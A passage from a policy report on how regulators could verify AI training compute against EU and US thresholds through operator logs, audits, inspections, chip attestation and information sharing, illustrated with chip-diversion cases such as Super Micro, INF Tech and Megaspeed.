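| Casper and colleagues | 60 | 1.05 × 10^25 |
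| European Commission | 54 | 9.45 × 10^24 |
| *Training Compute Thresholds* | 46 | 8.05 × 10^24 |

Casper and colleagues worry that developers will move work into exempt categories. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model but did not include the cost of training the teacher model. The Commission's rules leave similar loopholes. For example, they don't count compute used to generate publicly accessible data, so a developer might publish its own synthetic data and deduct the compute used to make it. Casper and colleagues would exempt only free resources from others, and suggest that regulators also count anything the developer released shortly before the project began, for example in the previous six months.

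Exemptions also weaken the operator's records as evidence. The operator can confirm that 4,096 chips ran for 60 days, but only the developer can say that six of those days were spent on experiments. *Training Compute Thresholds* advises against excluding particular techniques, because developers might have to run exempt and non-exempt work on separate hardware to tell the two apart.

Labelling each job would be cheaper. The contracts could add the following to clause 1 of the model terms:

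> For each job, the Supplier shall record, or have its own supplier record, the number and type of chips, the start and end times, and a label chosen by the Developer. If the company running the chips can measure utilisation, the record shall include it as a share of peak speed and state whether that figure counts repeated operations.

The regulator would then require the developer to explain each label by giving the job's purpose, the number format and any operations it leaves out. This resembles the itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose, in which developers justify their estimates and exemptions to an auditor. The calculation would start from everything the operator recorded, and the developer would have to justify each deduction, so any job it forgot to label would count towards the total.

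Some work runs on machines whose compute use neither the developer nor the operator can measure. For example, a developer may pay to generate data with another company's model over the internet. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate in such cases. They also want a separate cost threshold, because the developer may not know how much compute its purchases used but will have the bills.

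The Commission's 30% margin of error applies to the reported figure, so a developer that reported 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP would be within the margin even if the true total were as high as 1.09 × 10^25. This covers the whole difference between 40% and 50% utilisation in the running example. The developer is supposed to report its best estimate, not the lowest one it could defend, but a regulator would struggle to prove that it hadn't.

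A margin of that size makes sense for utilisation, especially before training has finished, but it is far too wide for chip-hours, which the operator counts for billing. A rule could require chip-hours to be accurate to within 1% and allow the wider margin only for estimated factors.

### Capacity and cumulative use

The US threshold of 12 million TPP measures how much computing a customer could do at any moment, and the EU threshold measures how much it has done over time. The 758 H100s that just exceed the US threshold would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation:

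758 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24

The two thresholds are therefore closer than they look, but only for a customer that keeps its chips running for about a year. *Training Compute Thresholds* reports that leading training runs usually last two to four months and are unlikely to exceed a year, so a customer with 758 H100s will rarely reach the EU threshold in a single run. A customer with 4,096 can reach it in 60 days, but if it rents them for a week at 50% utilisation, it will perform only 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

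A regulator enforcing a cumulative threshold should still ask for capacity. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate both capacity and total compute, because a developer may split its training between providers. If the developer in the example rented 4,096 chips for 30 days from one operator and then did the same with another, each operator would record about 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilisation. The size of each cluster would attract attention even though neither total would, and the regulator could then ask the developer where else it had trained the model.

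## How can the records be checked if the provider is not trusted?

All of these calculations rely on the operator's log. If the operator omits 1,000 of the 4,096 chips from the log, the calculated total for a run at 50% utilisation drops from 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP to 7.9 × 10^24, and the developer's model appears to fall below the EU threshold. The operator might do this as a favour to a large customer, or because the developer pays it to. The available checks range from a signature, which costs almost nothing, to sensor systems that still need research.

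### Signed statements

An officer of the operator can sign a statement that each month's log is complete. The developer can collect it with the log and needs nothing else from the operator. Having to sign may prompt staff to look for honest mistakes, and a false statement gives the developer or the regulator grounds for a claim. But a signature won't stop an operator that has decided to lie. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) makes the same point about end-use certificates, in which buyers of controlled goods state how they will use the goods, and advises companies to corroborate the certificates.

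### Reconciling five records

An auditor can do better through reconciliation, which means comparing records that different companies made for different reasons. The operator has to open its logs for the whole building, including other tenants' use, to the independent auditor provided for in the model terms.

Suppose the operator's building holds 6,000 H100s. The developer uses 4,096 of them, other tenants use 1,700, and 204 are spares that stay switched off. (These figures are invented.) The auditor would:

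1. add up the operator's log for the developer, which should come to 5,898,240 chip-hours;
2. check that the reseller billed the developer for the same number of chip-hours;
3. check the developer's training log, which should list 512 machines with eight chips each;
4. add up the chips in the log for all tenants, plus the spares, and compare the total with a chip inventory and the supplier's delivery list;
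5. work out how much electricity this use should have taken and compare it with the power company's bill.

At the rated 700 watts each, the 5,796 busy chips would use about 5.84 gigawatt-hours in 60 days, before cooling and other equipment. If the operator left 1,000 of the developer's chips out of its log, the auditor would find the following:

| Record | Complete log | Log without 1,000 chips |
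|---|---|---|
| Operator's log | 5,898,240 chip-hours | 4,458,240 chip-hours |
| Reseller's bill | 5,898,240 chip-hours | 5,898,240 chip-hours |
| Developer's training log | 512 machines | 512 machines |
| Chip inventory | 6,000 present, 6,000 accounted for | 6,000 present, 5,000 accounted for |
| Electricity for the chips | 5.84 GWh used, 5.84 GWh expected | 5.84 GWh used, 4.83 GWh expected |

The gap is 1.44 million chip-hours, which corresponds to about €2.9 million in rent and one gigawatt-hour of electricity.

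A dishonest operator would try to close these gaps. If the reseller and the developer cooperated, they could alter the bill and the training log to show 3,096 chips. The developer's own compute estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP wouldn't reveal the change, because it implies a utilisation of 43% on 4,096 chips and 57% on 3,096, and both are within the usual range for training. The inventory and the power bill are the most useful records because the supplier and the power company have little reason to help the developer stay below a threshold.

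The operator could claim that the missing chips stood idle. If an idle chip draws 100 watts, the chips should have used 4.98 gigawatt-hours in total, but the actual figure is 17% higher. An auditor who knew the building well would probably notice this discrepancy, but one who had to guess how much power the cooling used might not. The operator could also invent a tenant for the 1,000 chips, in which case the inventory and the power bill would match the log. The auditor would then have to ask for the tenant's contract and for bank records of the €2.9 million it supposedly paid.

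If the operator had instead secretly sold 1,000 chips but still logged them as busy, the building would use about one gigawatt-hour less electricity than expected.

### The proposed compute provisioning audit

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which Bruna Avellar and Erich Grunewald first published in August 2026 with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a regular audit of this kind. They call it a compute provisioning audit. It has four steps:

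1. The provider collects its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for the period and links them to each customer. It adds readings of utilisation or power where it has them.
2. It calculates each customer's total FLOP. If it can't measure utilisation, it uses a default or estimates the total from power use.
3. It adds up all the jobs for each customer and checks the sum against the chip-hours it billed.
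4. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total, with supporting records, to BIS or to an auditor that BIS has accredited.

The audit requires a provider to reveal a lot about its business, so it could be limited to customers that use more than a certain number of chip-hours in high-risk countries.

The provider performs all four steps itself, so the check in step 3 compares its own logs with its own bills. This would catch clerical errors and careless lies. A provider that removed 1,000 chips from both sets of records would pass, unless the auditor also obtained the supplier's delivery list or the power company's readings. Short rentals also create a timing problem. If the developer's 60 days began on 1 January, they would end in early March, but the half-year covered by the report would run until the end of June, by which time the developer could have released its model.

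Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit as "novel", meaning neither export enforcement nor any other verification system uses it yet. They rate its effectiveness as "medium", meaning it offers meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around it. Both ratings are their own judgement, and they did not test the audit.

The proposal also predates the Remote Access Rule. It describes cloud access as not directly regulated as of July 2026, and discusses a future limit on the FLOP that foreign providers may supply. The rule BIS issued limits capacity instead. An audit for that rule would have to record the most chips each customer could use at once, which the provider could take from the same allocation logs.

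### Visiting the data centre

An inventory is only useful if the chips on it exist. A US criminal case shows how someone might fake them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises an indictment, unsealed in March 2026, that charges three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro Computer with conspiring to send servers with advanced AI chips to China without a licence.

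According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their end user, and many of them went on to China in unmarked boxes. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's compliance team to inspect and tried to use some of the same replicas to pass an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

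These remain allegations against two of the men. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a former contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager, has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant.

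An inspector who only counted boxes and read serial numbers could easily have accepted such replicas. A warehouse is also a convenient place to display them, because nobody expects boxed servers to be running. Avellar and Grunewald draw several lessons for inspectors. They should:

- compare the identity papers of the people they meet with a list the company sent in advance, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm;
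- test the equipment to make sure it works;
- look for signs that someone has tampered with labels and stickers.

In a working data centre, an inspector could also choose some machines that are between jobs, run a short calculation on them and watch the power meter. If 1,000 chips went from 100 to 700 watts each, the load would rise by 0.6 megawatts. Non-working replicas of chips would draw no power and return no answer.

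The inspector can test a random sample instead of every chip. If 1,000 of the 4,096 chips were replicas, a sample of ten would miss all of them about 6% of the time, and a sample of 20 about 0.4% of the time. A smaller fraud takes many more tests to find. If only 41 chips (1%) were replicas, the inspector would have to test nearly 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. These odds hold only if the inspector chooses the chips, because an operator that chose them could keep every replica out of the sample.

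Video inspections are cheaper than visits. Staff can carry a camera through the building while an auditor asks them to open a particular rack or hold up a code, to show that the picture is live. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as less effective than a visit, partly because AI can now generate fake video in real time. They also suggest asking operators to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Operators already replace faulty chips, about nine in 2,000 per year in one study, so returning a few more would not disrupt them much. An operator that had sold its chips to someone in another country would struggle to meet the deadline, but the check would not reveal whose work the chips had done, because they carry no record of it.

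Inspections also cover only the buildings that inspectors know about. Early nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities, which contributed to the failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. Similarly, a perfect inventory of the operator's building would not reveal chips the developer had rented elsewhere.

### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses?

Government inspectors can't visit every data centre. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) discusses a Commerce Department audit that found US regulators weren't consistently checking where controlled exports to China ended up. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Grunewald and a co-author, proposes that private firms do part of this work. BIS would accredit and supervise the firms, and importers of certain goods would have to hire one. The firms would look for diverted goods through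 on-site inspections and other methods. No such accreditation system exists yet.

If importers hire their own auditors, the audit firms will depend on the clients they check, as other gatekeepers do. The Super Micro indictment contains an extreme example. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* (Scannell, 2026) reports that Sun allegedly sent photos and videos of the replicas to a compliance auditor who should have been inspecting them but was allegedly "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the company under inspection.

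Research on factory audits suggests that who employs the auditor affects what the audit finds. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, used data from a global clothing brand that obtained auditors in four ways. The brand's own employees recorded more violations at its suppliers than outside auditors did, which she interprets as a sign of better audits. This evidence comes from a single brand, and it doesn't mean that AI developers should send their own staff, because their incentives differ. A clothing brand that worries about its reputation wants to find bad working conditions, but a developer near the threshold would prefer an audit that undercounts the chips. The closest equivalent to the brand's own auditors would be an auditor employed by the regulator.

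Accreditation can make private auditors more careful, because a firm that loses it loses all its clients at once. Suppose each audit earns the firm €300,000 a year, and reporting a problem costs it that client. A firm with 20 clients would lose €6 million a year if it lost its accreditation, so it has a financial reason to report the problem if the chance of getting caught for staying silent is above 5%. The regulator could achieve this by repeating slightly more than one audit in 20. For a firm with only two clients, the chance would have to be above 50%, so a regulator that relied on small local auditors would need to recheck much of their work.

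Audits would be safer if the companies paying for them did not choose the auditor. Operators or developers could pay into a common fund, and the regulator could assign an accredited firm to each building and replace that firm every few years. The model terms already let the regulator appoint an auditor, so they would not need to change. Auditors should also be barred from accepting gifts or hospitality from the companies they audit.

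### Checks that use the chips themselves

An auditor who suspects that a serial number is false can check the chip through attestation. Advanced AI chips each contain a unique secret key. The auditor sends a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the auditor checks the signature against information from the manufacturer. A plastic replica would fail because it has no key, and a recording of an earlier answer would fail because the number is new each time. If the auditor did this every hour for 60 days, the 4,096 chips would return 5,898,240 signed answers, one for each chip-hour in the operator's log.

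Those answers would be good evidence that the chips existed and were switched on, but they would not identify the customer or the work. Someone who extracted the key from a chip could also answer from another machine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as the main security problem for remote location checks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then using attestation to confirm the results, because attestation takes more time.

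Attestation can also help locate a chip. A trusted server at a known place sends a message and measures how long the chip takes to reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most about 200 kilometres away. A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The check could detect that an operator had moved chips abroad while keeping them in its log, but it cannot measure how much computing they did.

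Operators can interfere with the measurement by routing messages indirectly to hide where a chip is, or by using unusually fast private lines to make it seem closer to a server than it is. Someone who took over the trusted server could invent the results. The check also doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

Even so, location checks are closer to practical use than most technical methods. Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a basic version for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own, reportedly starting with its newer Blackwell chips. They estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form of location check for exported AI chips.

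### Re-running part of the work

The regulator can also check the developer's account of the training run without relying on the operator's log. Developers regularly save snapshots of the model during training. A verifier could pick a few random stretches of the run, load the snapshot from the start of each, repeat the training steps with the same data, and compare the result with the next snapshot. If the two match closely enough, the developer's description of those steps is probably true, and the verifier knows how many operations the steps took. Multiplying the operations per step by the number of steps in the whole run gives the total.

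This would catch a developer that understated the size of its model or described part of the main run as a small experiment. The verifier would also have to check that the first snapshot was untrained, since otherwise the developer could leave out earlier work. Repeating 0.1% of the run in the example would take 5,898 chip-hours, or about four days on 64 H100s.

The developer has to hand over its code, data and snapshots, which are among its most valuable secrets. The check would therefore have to run on a computer cluster that both the developer and the verifier trust, and few, if any, exist. Baker and colleagues also list recognising code and data designed to fool the check as an unsolved problem. But the regulator has power over the developer, so it could require the developer to keep snapshots even if the operator refused to cooperate.

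### Measuring everything the cluster does

Re-running confirms only the jobs that the developer declares. To rule out a hidden training run, the verifier also has to account for the rest of the cluster's capacity. Over 60 days, the 6,000 chips in the example building could supply 8.64 million chip-hours. If the verifier confirmed 8.2 million chip-hours of declared work and idle time, only 0.44 million would be unaccounted for. A training run above the threshold would need 1.4 million, even with the chips running at full speed with 8-bit numbers.

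To avoid relying on the operator's own count, Baker and colleagues would attach sensors, such as power meters, to the cluster and estimate its total compute use from the readings. The estimate can be approximate, but it must be more accurate in larger buildings. With 6,000 chips, an error of 16% comes to about 1.4 million chip-hours, and a larger error could hide a run above the threshold. With 60,000 chips, the error would have to stay below 1.6%, which seems very difficult because a chip's power use depends so much on the work it is doing.

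Baker and colleagues also describe network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange so that a verifier can compare it with the declared job. Technicians could add some versions to existing clusters, but the strongest would need new hardware next to the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting a second processor in a tamper-proof case with each AI chip. This processor could sign a statement that a model took less than a given amount of FLOP without revealing the exact figure, and the case would erase its secret key if anyone tried to open it. Such a statement would be almost ideal for the EU, because it would show whether a model was above or below the threshold and reveal little else. Several technical problems remain unsolved.

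Baker and colleagues, whose working paper had not yet been formally peer reviewed, expect that people will probably be able to get around both the chip-based checks and the external devices until research advances substantially. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods it examined needed years of development. But both papers consider governments determined to cheat. A commercial operator that wants to please a customer has far fewer resources, so a power meter that a state could fool may be enough to deter it.

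Staff can reveal false records without any new technology. An operator that leaves 1,000 chips out of its log needs help from engineers and probably from someone in accounts. The developer's contracts could require the operator to give its staff a confidential way to contact the auditor and forbid it from punishing them for doing so. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, though their success depends on how many people know about the fraud and how loyal they are.

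### What a contract can secure

The developer can ask for many of these checks in its contracts, but several also need equipment or access that neither the developer nor the reseller can provide.

| Check | What the contract can require | What else the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | The operator's signature | Nothing |
| Reconciliation | Logs, bills, inventory, and permission for the supplier and the power company to confirm their figures | Cooperation from those companies |
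| Inspection | Entry at short notice and tests on machines the inspector chooses | Physical access and trained inspectors |
| Attestation | Answers to the auditor's requests throughout the rental | Chips with secure keys, and the manufacturer's help |
| Location by signal delay | Permission to install the software and contact the chips | Suitable chip software and trusted servers nearby |
| Re-running | Records of each job from the operator | The developer's snapshots, code and data, and a trusted cluster |
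| Sensors and network taps | Permission to install and maintain them | Physical access and devices that still need development |

The parties should agree on all of these except the signed statement before training starts. An auditor can compare old bills a year later, but cannot check a chip's identity once the rental has ended.

### G42's announced framework

The most relevant pilot announced in 2026 comes from G42, a compute provider. The Abu Dhabi AI company, which has US approval to buy advanced Nvidia chips, released its plans in late February (The National, 2026). In its announcement, G42 stated an "intent to develop and implement" a framework for securing US-designed AI chips in its data centres. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* adds that the company wants to use cryptography to track how much compute its regulated clusters use, down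 to individual tokens, and to keep continuous logs.

G42 hopes that other countries in Pax Silica will copy the framework. Pax Silica is a US State Department initiative on economic security, which the United Arab Emirates joined on 14 January 2026. Its other members include Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom (UAE Embassy, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*). A token count could be very useful to a compute regulator. If the log also recorded each model's size and whether the chips were training or running it, an auditor could estimate the FLOP directly instead of guessing the utilisation.

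Avellar and Grunewald still described the framework as under development in August, and G42 does not appear to have published any test results. The company would also monitor its own clusters. Cryptography can stop anyone from changing an entry after the system has signed it, but a provider that controls the system might be able to keep some jobs out of the log. An outside auditor would still have to compare the log with the chips in the building and the electricity they used.

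## Where do such chains fail?

An auditor can check an operator's log only if a chain of contracts connects the operator to a company that the regulator can penalise. Sometimes no such chain exists. In other cases the chain is complete, but the companies in it don't know how the compute is used or don't want the regulator to know.

### Operators the chain does not reach

An operator could buy its chips second-hand and rent them only to developers that sell nothing in the EU. None of its customers or suppliers would then be bound, so nobody could use a contract to make it disclose anything. One remedy is to attach the duty to the chips, as US export law already does. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* explains that foreign companies that resell US chips are also liable, and that BIS can impose civil penalties on them by itself, whereas an arrest requires an indictment and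 extradition. The US can also pressure the host country. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports or adding companies to the Entity List, which names those that need a licence to receive US technology.

A penalty doesn't create a record of how the compute was used, though. The same paper acknowledges that keeping track of chips once a foreign company owns them may be impractical unless governments cooperate, because it requires access to company records and possibly an inspection.

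The EU's duty can also take effect too late. A developer with no European business might train a model on this operator's chips and decide a year later to sell the model in the EU. The duty would apply from then on, but the developer would not have asked for the logs during training. The EU could presume that a model without usage records is above the threshold. That would give developers everywhere a reason to collect records, but it would be harsh on those that never expected to need them.

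If the developer owns the foreign data centre, the regulator can demand the logs directly from the developer. But those logs then come from the company whose model is in question, and no landlord or reseller has separate bills to check them against. The regulator could require the developer to admit an outside auditor and to let the chip supplier and the power company confirm what they supplied. This works only if the regulator knows about the data centre, and a developer could leave one off its list, especially if an affiliate with a different name runs it.

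A chain can also fail because a lease is missing from the list. A developer that reads every listed contract before training will notice if the reseller has omitted the onward duty, but it won't see an undisclosed lease. Suppose the operator runs short of chips and borrows 500 from a neighbour for two weeks. If the contract listed the serial numbers at the start, regular attestation would reveal the unfamiliar chips, but it would not give anyone a right to the neighbour's logs.

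### How reliability falls with length

Even a complete chain can lose or distort a record on the way. Suppose four links separate the machines from the regulator, and each independently passes on a true record nine times in ten. The chance that all four do so is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

The regulator would therefore receive a true record only about 66% of the time. The 90% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

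| Chance that each link passes on a true record | Two links | Four links | Six links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 53% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 74% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% |

For a chain of four links to be right 90% of the time, each link would have to be right more than 97% of the time. Shortening the chain may be easier. Under the model terms, for example, the operator sends its signed records straight to the developer or its auditor.

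The calculation also treats the links as independent, which is doubtful. A reseller that bases its bill on the operator's count will copy any mistake in it. Two companies that have the same owner, or that could both lose the same large customer, have the same reason to falsify a record.

Shared causes of failure can raise the average success rate while making the important cases much worse. Suppose there are 100 chains of four links each. In 80 of them, the model is nowhere near the threshold, and each link passes on a true record 98% of the time. In the other 20, the model is close to the threshold, and each link does so only 58% of the time. The average for a single link is 90%. About 76 of the 100 chains deliver a true record, compared with 66 if links failed independently, but only about two of the 20 chains near the threshold do. A regulator that tested its scheme on a random sample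 of developers could easily conclude that it worked well.

### Three totals below the threshold

A regulator can receive true records from every provider and still miss a model above the threshold. At 50% utilisation, the developer's 60-day rental of 4,096 H100s comes to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer instead rented the same number of chips for 20 days from each of three providers, the records would look like this:

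| | Chip-hours | FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each provider | 1,966,080 | 3.5 × 10^24 | No |
| All three together | 5,898,240 | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |

Splitting the work also weakens the rule of thumb that a rental below 1.4 million H100-hours can't have crossed the threshold on its own. Each of the three rentals is above that limit, but if the developer had used five providers, each would have recorded only about 1.18 million chip-hours. A regulator that ignored rentals below the limit would then have missed the whole run. The linked-site test in the US rule doesn't solve this, because it adds up capacity at connected sites, and these rentals could run one after another at unconnected sites.

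If a developer splits its training equally among three providers, the simplest way to measure the total is for the developer to name the same auditor in all three contracts. The auditor can then add up the providers' records without any provider learning about the others. But the developer could still hide a third of its training by not telling the auditor about one provider.

### Information sharing between providers

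Providers could find the missing third by comparing their customers. Banks in the United States can legally do something similar when a customer spreads suspicious payments over several banks so that none of them sees the pattern. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets banks share information about possible money laundering or terrorist financing. Each bank must first register with the Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN, and take steps to confirm that the other has registered. They must keep the information secure and use it only for permitted purposes. In return, the law protects them from liability for sharing it, including under their contracts with the customer.

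A version for compute would let registered providers ask one another about a developer's chip-hours. Sharing under section 314(b) of the banking law is voluntary and starts from a suspicion, but a rental of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP is ordinary business and would not raise one. A compute scheme would therefore need an automatic trigger, such as any rental above 500,000 chip-hours, and a duty to report. Otherwise, a provider that wanted to keep the developer as a customer could choose not to ask.

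Confidentiality is a serious obstacle. A developer's chip-hours reveal roughly when it is training and how large its next model may be, and some large cloud companies develop competing models. A legal protection like the one for US banks would stop the developer from suing under US law, but it couldn't undo the damage from a leak and might not protect an operator in another country.

Competition law raises a separate concern. Only a few companies can supply very large clusters. If they regularly told each other who was renting how much, they could infer who had spare capacity and keep prices high without discussing prices. They could also agree to refuse a particular developer and claim they were being cautious.

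A central clearing house would reduce both problems. Each provider would send it the customer's identity, the chip type and the chip-hours, and would learn nothing about other providers. The clearing house would add up the reports for each customer and alert the regulator when a total came near the threshold. Replacing names with codes would help only if the clearing house issued the codes. If providers calculated them from published company numbers, anyone could work out the code for every well-known AI developer.

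The clearing house would also have to avoid counting the same work twice. If the operator and the reseller both reported the rental in the running example, the total would come to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.05 × 10^25. A shared reference number for each rental would prevent this. But a developer that rented through three subsidiaries would still appear as three customers unless someone had traced their common owner.

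### Hidden owners and companies that do not ask

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes stronger know-your-customer checks to find such owners. Exporters would use specialised software to search company filings and other public records for links to restricted companies. The paper rates this as moderately effective, but only as a check before a sale. Such a check doesn't reveal later changes of owner. A register may also correctly name the shareholder but omit whoever supplied the money or gives the instructions.

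A company may also prefer not to know what happens further down the chain. According to the same paper, Nvidia and the companies that build servers from its chips are not responsible for what later resellers do unless they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion, so knowing less reduces their legal risk. To prevent this, BIS guidance forbids exporters to "self-blind", or avoid information they could have had, and requires them to inquire when they see a warning sign. The November rule goes further by presuming knowledge when a data centre won't answer questions about its customers.

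Sellers still have some choice over what they ask. A seller who asks who owns the data centre can get a true and reassuring answer even if every customer is a restricted company. In one of the two best-known cases in Southeast Asia, the companies nearest the chips apparently knew the customer all along, while much about the other case remains unclear.

### INF Tech and the chips in Jakarta

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up developing AI for finance and health, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US companies could not sell to China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* retells the investigation and names four companies in the chain:

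| Company | Part in the deal | What it reportedly knew or asked |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (US) | Sold the chips to Aivres | Said its compliance team evaluates and clears partners before shipment |
| Aivres (US) | Sold 32 server racks to Indosat | Found INF Tech as a client for Indosat, so it knew the intended user |
| Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison (Indonesia) | Bought the racks for about $100 million | Had INF Tech's contract before it bought them; said US and Chinese customers go through the same regulation |
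| INF Tech (China) | Rented the computing power | Said it does no military research and complies with US export controls |

At 72 chips per rack, 32 racks hold 2,304 chips. Their combined total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US rules, is about 82.9 million, nearly seven times the limit that now triggers a licence requirement. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 56 days.

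Retellings of the Wall Street Journal's investigation differ on where the chips are. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that the servers arrived in China, while Tom's Hardware places them at Indosat's site in Jakarta. Jakarta is much more likely because the Journal's own subheading, reproduced in The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025), places the chips in Indonesia.

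Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal. Neither Indosat nor INF Tech was on the Entity List, and the chips had not gone to China. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule might have stopped the sale, but BIS had decided not to enforce it. A former US assistant secretary of commerce, quoted by PC Gamer, said this left companies "to do their own due diligence".

BIS might now disagree with the lawyers. A year later, it announced a reading of the 2023 rule under which the sale needed a licence if INF Tech was the data centre's main user. The published accounts don't give INF Tech's share of the site.

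Aivres's ownership is also uncertain. PC Gamer reports that a third of its parent company belongs to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US put on its trade blacklist in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. Tom's Hardware, however, notes that Aivres does not publicly disclose its ownership. Representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder heads the AI institute, reportedly took part in the negotiations, but only INF Tech signed the contract. It is unclear whether the university was going to use any of the computing power.

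Nobody in this chain seems to have needed to deceive anyone. Aivres and Indosat knew who the customer was, but no known contract or rule required them to report how much computing the customer did. Before a similar sale, the US rule would now require the supplier to ask Indosat who its customers are, but not how many chip-hours they use.

### Megaspeed and its missing users

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company part-owned by the Chinese central government. 7Road split it off in 2023. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) uses trade records to trace Megaspeed's supply of Nvidia chips. The chips went mainly to Aivres, which sold servers containing them to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments worth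 nearly $2 billion. Megaspeed put the hardware in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China.

The New York Times found that Megaspeed belonged to a shell company whose Singaporean director, James Tan, owned it. Staff at the shell company's registered address didn't know how to reach him. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) cites company filings showing that Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. The source of the money is unclear. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, concludes only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

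Nvidia's compliance team determined that Megaspeed belonged to a company based outside China with no Chinese shareholders, and Nvidia staff visited the data centres several times. The ownership finding could be correct without showing who used the chips. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office, a human resources manager told them that most of the clients were Chinese.

An official from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia in September 2024, and officials were worried afterwards because Nvidia hardware was still in its boxes. Some companies show equipment to inspectors and then ship it elsewhere, and in the Super Micro case the defendants allegedly displayed replicas. Usage records might have alerted officials sooner, since a chip in a box logs no chip-hours and draws no power.

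In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to a government statement reported in Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. In October 2025, Nvidia told The New York Times that its employees had just visited again and found no evidence of diversion, but it did not explain why Megaspeed's orders had stopped. The two statements are compatible, but a regulator that relied on Nvidia's public account would have missed the most important fact, that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

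Much of this trade was probably lawful at the time, or at least widely thought to be. Aivres could buy Nvidia's chips because it was a US company, and Speedmatrix could bring them into Malaysia without a permit. Renting computing power to Chinese customers was a grey area. But the purchases would have been illegal if Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary, so their legality depends on who really controlled the company.

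The more serious claim, that some chips went on to China, remains unproven:

- US officials suspected it in 2025 but had no conclusive evidence. By mid-November 2026, the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation and had disclosed no charges.
- Singapore's authorities suspect that servers bound for Malaysia went elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left his country, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports.
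- Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed site and found racks but no chips, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). That account rests on one unnamed official, who also alleged that much of the hardware had gone to China.

On 23 November 2026, the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, over concerns about chip diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could establish where the chips are, but Megaspeed chose the firm, and counting the chips won't show who used them.

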